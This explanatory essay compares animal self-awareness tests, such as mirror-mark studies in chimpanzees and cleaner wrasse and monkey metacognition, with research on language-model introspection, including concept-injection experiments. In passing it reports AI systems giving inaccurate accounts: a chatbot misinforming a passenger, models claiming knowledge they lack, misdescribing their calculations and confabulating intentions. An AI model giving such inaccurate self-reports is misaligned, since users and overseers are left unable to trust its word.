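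Companies sometimes try to shift the blame to their software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. When he sought compensation, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot was intelligent or conscious.

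The wording matters more when a law applies only to "intelligent" systems. If the law's definition of intelligence also required consciousness, a regulator would have to prove that a product feels something before checking whether it was safe, and nobody knows how to prove that. This is a strong reason to use Bryson's definition in laws, but it doesn't answer Searle or Jefferson.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the problem by regulating AI systems without any test of intelligence or consciousness. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after its release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a mechanical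 thermostat, which is intelligent by Bryson's definition, falls outside the law. The Act places its duties on the companies and other bodies that supply or use these systems.

### Words and facts

In his 2011 article "Verbal Disputes", David Chalmers suggested that people can find out whether they are arguing only about a word by agreeing to stop using it and seeing whether they still disagree about anything.

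Much of the argument about a chatbot disappears if people stop using the word "intelligence". Crane and Agüera y Arcas can agree that it wrote a correct program in ten minutes. Someone who sides with Davidson can add that it did so without reflecting on its reasons, and someone who sides with Bryson may not think that matters. The word "mind" causes similar disputes. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, told TIME that people's views on how many things have minds often follow from how they define the term. In one broad sense that Peter Godfrey-Smith describes in the same article, a single-celled organism would have a mind because it has a clear boundary, but a plant probably would not.

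A definition of intelligence can't settle whether the chatbot feels anything. Two people who disagree about whether there is something it is like to be the chatbot would still disagree if they both stopped using the words "mind" and "intelligent". *AI and Consciousness* treats this as a real dispute about machines, and cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

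In some tasks, doing the right thing at the right time may well require a system to monitor what it knows, even though Bryson's definition doesn't mention this. For example, an agent that is about to delete a user's files should stop and ask if it isn't sure which folder the user meant. To do this well, it needs some measure of its own uncertainty, which is a simple kind of metacognition. A designer could instead make it ask every time, but users would soon tire of this and start approving its requests without reading them.

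## What do tests of self-awareness show in animals and machines?

An AI agent may tell its user that it is sure which folder to delete. This statement is useful only if it depends on something in the agent that tracks how likely the agent is to be right. A model that had only learned to imitate confident writing could produce the same words. Animals cannot report on themselves in words, so psychologists have spent more than fifty years on tests of self-awareness that do not require language.

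### Red dye on chimpanzees

The best-known test uses a mirror. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, the psychologist Gordon Gallup describes keeping young wild-born chimpanzees, one at a time, for ten days in a small cage facing a full-length mirror in an otherwise empty room. At first they treated the reflection as a stranger, bobbing, calling and threatening. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves. They picked food from between their teeth, groomed places they couldn't otherwise see, blew bubbles and made faces.

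Gallup thought the chimpanzees had recognised themselves, but he expected other researchers to doubt his impressions. He therefore anaesthetised each one, took the mirror away and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't smell or feel it. Once the animals had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again. They now touched the marks more than 25 times as often, and some looked at their fingers afterwards and sniffed them. Other chimpanzees, which had never seen a mirror before, ignored the dye and behaved as though they had met another chimpanzee.

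Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror* quotes Gallup's 1970 report, which called this "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes later suggested that the chimpanzees might still have been drowsy during the count without the mirror, and might have touched their faces more later because they had woken up. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply with a 1997 experiment in which chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear much more than the unmarked ones. They did so as soon as the mirror appeared and then lost interest, whereas an animal waking up should have touched both sides more and more.

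That reply is convincing, and it means that chimpanzees connect the image with their own bodies. But a concept of self may involve much more than this. An engineer could program a robot to find the shape in its camera image that moves in step with its own motors, and to wipe off any red patch it finds there. The robot would pass the test with only a simple model of its own body.

### A fish that scrapes its throat

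The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections, but the attacks stopped within a week. Meanwhile, the fish did odd things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down. The researchers then injected a small brown mark under the skin of four fish's throats, where the fish could see it only in a mirror.

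A wrasse has no hands to touch a mark with, but many fish scrape themselves on sand or stones to remove parasites. Three of the four wrasse scraped their throats, 37 times in all, but only when they had both a brown mark and a mirror. They did not scrape after an injection of transparent gel or while a sheet covered the mirror. The researchers concluded that the fish had passed the test but that this did not make them self-aware. They added that it would be unfair to treat the same result as proof of self-awareness in one kind of animal but not in another.

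In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) objected that an injected mark probably hurts or itches. Rhesus monkeys usually fail the mirror test, but those with a head implant, which they can feel as well as see, use a mirror to groom around it. Gallup instead suggested, according to Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that the wrasse mistook their reflection for another fish and were signalling to encourage it to remove its parasite.

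Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tried to answer both in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. All 14 new fish scraped the standard brown mark in front of a mirror, and none did so without one. When the researchers injected the mark about 3 millimetres deep instead of less than 1, the fish scraped just as much with no mirror. So a mark that really irritates the fish makes them scrape even when they can't see it. But the standard mark could still cause an itch too faint to make a fish scrape until it also sees what looks like a parasite, which is closer to what de Waal had in mind.

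The reply to Gallup is stronger. Six fish with brown marks spent two hours looking through glass at another wrasse with the same mark, and none of them scraped. If scraping were a signal to a fish with a parasite, these six would be expected to scrape.

In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues replaced the mirror with photographs, which can't move in step with the fish. Wrasse attack strangers, but after passing the mirror test, ten fish made only about 2 aggressive moves in five minutes against a picture of their own face on a stranger's body, compared with 19 against a stranger's face on their own body. Eight other fish saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat. Six then scraped their own throats, although three of the six did so only once. None scraped their throats when shown a marked photograph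 of a fish they knew.

Kohda's group has made bolder claims over time, and in the photograph study they credit the fish with a mental image of their own faces and perhaps private self-awareness. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*. They marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, and six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. The researchers argue that associative learning could not work so fast, so the fish must already have had a sense of self.

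But some learning is very fast, as when chicks learned to avoid a bitter bead after one peck. All nine wrasse spent a period approaching the reflection and watching it as they moved, so they had a chance to learn that it moved when they did.

The results with photographs are hard to explain unless a wrasse links one particular face to its own body. That link is a representation of itself, though possibly a very narrow one. All four wrasse studies come from the same laboratory in Osaka, so an independent replication would now be more useful than another variation of the experiment. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, still accept self-recognition only in humans and some great apes.

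### Clever animals that fail

If the pass rate measured self-awareness, the wrasse would be far ahead of the chimpanzee. In their 2022 paper, Kohda and colleagues collected these approximate figures:

| Species | Number tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 94% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Chimpanzee | 97 | 40% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
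| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% |

It would be strange to conclude that most chimpanzees have no idea of themselves. Many other good problem solvers, including monkeys, parrots and most crows, fail the mirror test outright. Gallup gave one macaque over 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, without success. Another team tried and failed to teach a baboon to recognise itself by rewarding it with raisins. Gallup and colleagues report that skill with tools is unrelated to self-recognition among macaques and capuchin monkeys.

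An animal may fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about paint on its face, because it avoids staring at what looks like a stranger, or because it relies on smell. Dogs pay more attention to their own urine with a new odour added than to either the urine or the odour alone. The result can also depend on the colour of the mark. Six wrasse that scraped at brown marks ignored blue and green ones, presumably because those didn't look like parasites, so a test using only blue marks would have recorded all six as failing.

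Researchers can sometimes rule out such explanations. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* describes gorillas that failed the mirror test even though a separate control had shown that they were interested in marks and willing to touch them. Experimenters have also set two mirrors at an angle so that monkeys could not make eye contact with their reflections, but the monkeys still did not explore their own bodies. These failures deserve more weight than most, although a few gorillas seem to have passed in other studies.

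An animal can fail even a well-controlled mirror test without mistaking its reflection for a stranger. Monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden food, and de Waal describes female capuchins that made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with unfamiliar monkeys. He thinks self-awareness comes in degrees and that every animal needs a little of it. For example, a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight.

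### Declining a test

A monkey may know its own weight but not know what it remembers. Researchers test for the second kind of self-knowledge, a form of metacognition, by letting an animal refuse a question.

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys watched a series of images and then had to remember the order of two of them. In tests of this type, the animal can take the test and win a large reward for a correct answer, or decline it and receive a small reward for certain. The test was harder when fewer images had come between the two, and the monkeys declined these harder tests more often. They were also less accurate on trials where they could not decline than on tests they had chosen to take, whereas a monkey that declined at random would have been equally accurate on both.

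*Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (Le Pelley, 2012) argues that simple reinforcement learning can explain why monkeys decline difficult trials, even though they seem to know when they don't know. Suppose a monkey has to classify patches of dots as dense or sparse. A correct answer earns three pellets, a wrong answer earns none, and declining earns two. If the monkey gets 90% of the clearly dense or sparse patches right, answering earns 2.7 pellets on average, which is more than it would get by declining. If it gets only half of the medium patches right, answering earns 1.5, so it does better to decline. After enough trials, the monkey will learn to decline medium patches, and it need not consult its own state of mind to do so.

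The explanation works less well for the order of images, because the difficulty of that test depends on how far apart two pictures were in a list the monkey can no longer see. The monkey would have to associate declining with something inside itself, such as a weak memory or a moment's hesitation. That may still be simple association, but many researchers would call association with an inner signal a basic form of metacognition.

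Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that low-level association cannot fully explain how primates behave in these tests. They also discuss the concern that an animal may decline to answer only because neither answer attracts it strongly. One remedy is to ask for the judgement after the animal has answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys picked out a picture they had seen before and then placed a bet. They chose the riskier bet more often when they had been right, even though it was too late to avoid answering.

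Neither version shows that a monkey is aware of being unsure. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal could be uncertain or anxious and react to that state without representing it as its own uncertainty. In studies, monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex sometimes misjudged their own memory, behaving as if they didn't know things they did know. This suggests that remembering and judging one's memory are separate processes, but leaves open whether the monkey experiences either.

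### What a model's word is worth

Language models readily describe their own thoughts, but developers train them on a lot of text in which people describe theirs. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such text teaches a model to act like something that introspects, whether or not it does. Even a true statement may not be evidence of introspection, since a model can correctly call itself a transformer just because its developers trained it to. Models also sometimes claim knowledge they lack, and they may misdescribe how they do a calculation.

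One way round this is to ask a model about something that no human has described. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of decisions in which it takes the cautious option, never using the word "cautious", and then ask how it makes decisions. If it replies that it is careful, it can't have copied this from a description of itself, because none exists. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to identify tendencies they had learned. But this training might make the model more likely to mention caution in any answer. Researchers could check for this by also asking the model about other people's decisions and seeing whether it calls everybody careful.

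*Looking Inward* (2024) used a better control. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data to predict the same properties of the first models' answers. The first models predicted themselves more accurately than the other models did, although both should have done equally well if only the information in the data mattered. The first models were also calibrated, meaning roughly that predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

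A model may have this advantage simply because it can work out what it would answer and report a feature of that answer, which no other model can do in quite the same way. This would be a kind of privileged access, but it needn't involve watching its own thoughts. Predicting an answer is also different from knowing whether it will be correct, so a model could be very good at predicting its own wrong answers without knowing that they are wrong.

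### Injected concepts

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used a method similar to Gallup's dye test. He made a change inside the model that its input did not reveal, then compared the model's reports with and without the change.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded them while the model received a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern for bread:

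*v*<sub>bread</sub> = *a*<sub>bread</sub> − average of *a* for other words

He could then add this pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought in this way, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word for it, and also name the thought correctly. If the word had already appeared, the model might have inferred the injection from its own odd text.

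When concepts were injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. An injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

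The 20% detection rate is strong evidence that the model's reports sometimes depend on its internal state, because the model raised no false alarms and could hardly have guessed the words. The rate is still too low for reliable detection.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could take over its answers completely. After an injection of "vegetables", it replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models that had learned only to predict text did no better with injections than without them.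 Opus 4.1 was among the strongest models he tested, and newer ones may do better.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same task, with injections on half the trials, and scores detecting an injection separately from naming it. A model might detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Lindsey found a hint of this with random patterns that stood for no known concept. When these were injected at high strength, the model reported an injected thought in 9 out of 100 trials, but the words it offered showed no discernible pattern.

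The experiment can confirm that a model detected an injected concept and named it correctly, but not the rest of what the model said. When Lindsey injected "constellations", the model described a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper. The experiment could not check whether the model had any such experience, and human writing contains many similar descriptions. Lindsey does not claim that the models are conscious.

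In another experiment, Lindsey set the model's previous answer to the out-of-place word "bread" and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model called it an accident. If he also injected the pattern for bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This made the answer wrong, because Lindsey had supplied the word, so a self-report can be false even when it depends on a real internal state.

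### Does self-monitoring help, and do the tests agree?

The rhesus monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were better at solving problems. A student who skips every question she is unsure of will get a higher proportion right without having learned anything.

Monitoring helps more when an animal can do something about its doubt. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas have all had to find food hidden in one of several tubes, and could bend down to look inside before they chose. They looked more often when they had not seen the experimenter hide the food. When looking took more effort, they looked less often when they didn't need to, but still looked when they did. Monitoring seems to have saved them effort and prevented mistakes.

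The experiments on models provide much less evidence of a benefit, because they measured whether a model could report on itself, not whether this improved its other work. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were also the best at detecting injections, so the two abilities might grow together, but performance on the task did not correlate strongly with general capability among the other models.

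Success on one kind of test is also a poor predictor of success on another. Rhesus monkeys decline tests they are likely to fail, but they do not pass the ordinary mirror test. Gorillas check the tubes when they need to, yet most studies have found no convincing self-recognition in them. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they can reliably work out what somebody else believes. Some adults with brain damage can no longer recognise themselves in mirrors but can still work out what others believe.

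Self-awareness is similarly uneven in models. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best about two-thirds of the way through its layers, while its judgement about "bread" was most sensitive to an earlier layer, so the two abilities probably rely on different processes. Every model he tested could keep a word such as "aquariums" active in its layers while writing about something else, but most were poor at noticing a word he had put there. Someone who needs an agent to know when it is unsure about a user's files therefore has to test that specific ability, by comparing the agent's confidence with how often it picks the wrong folder.
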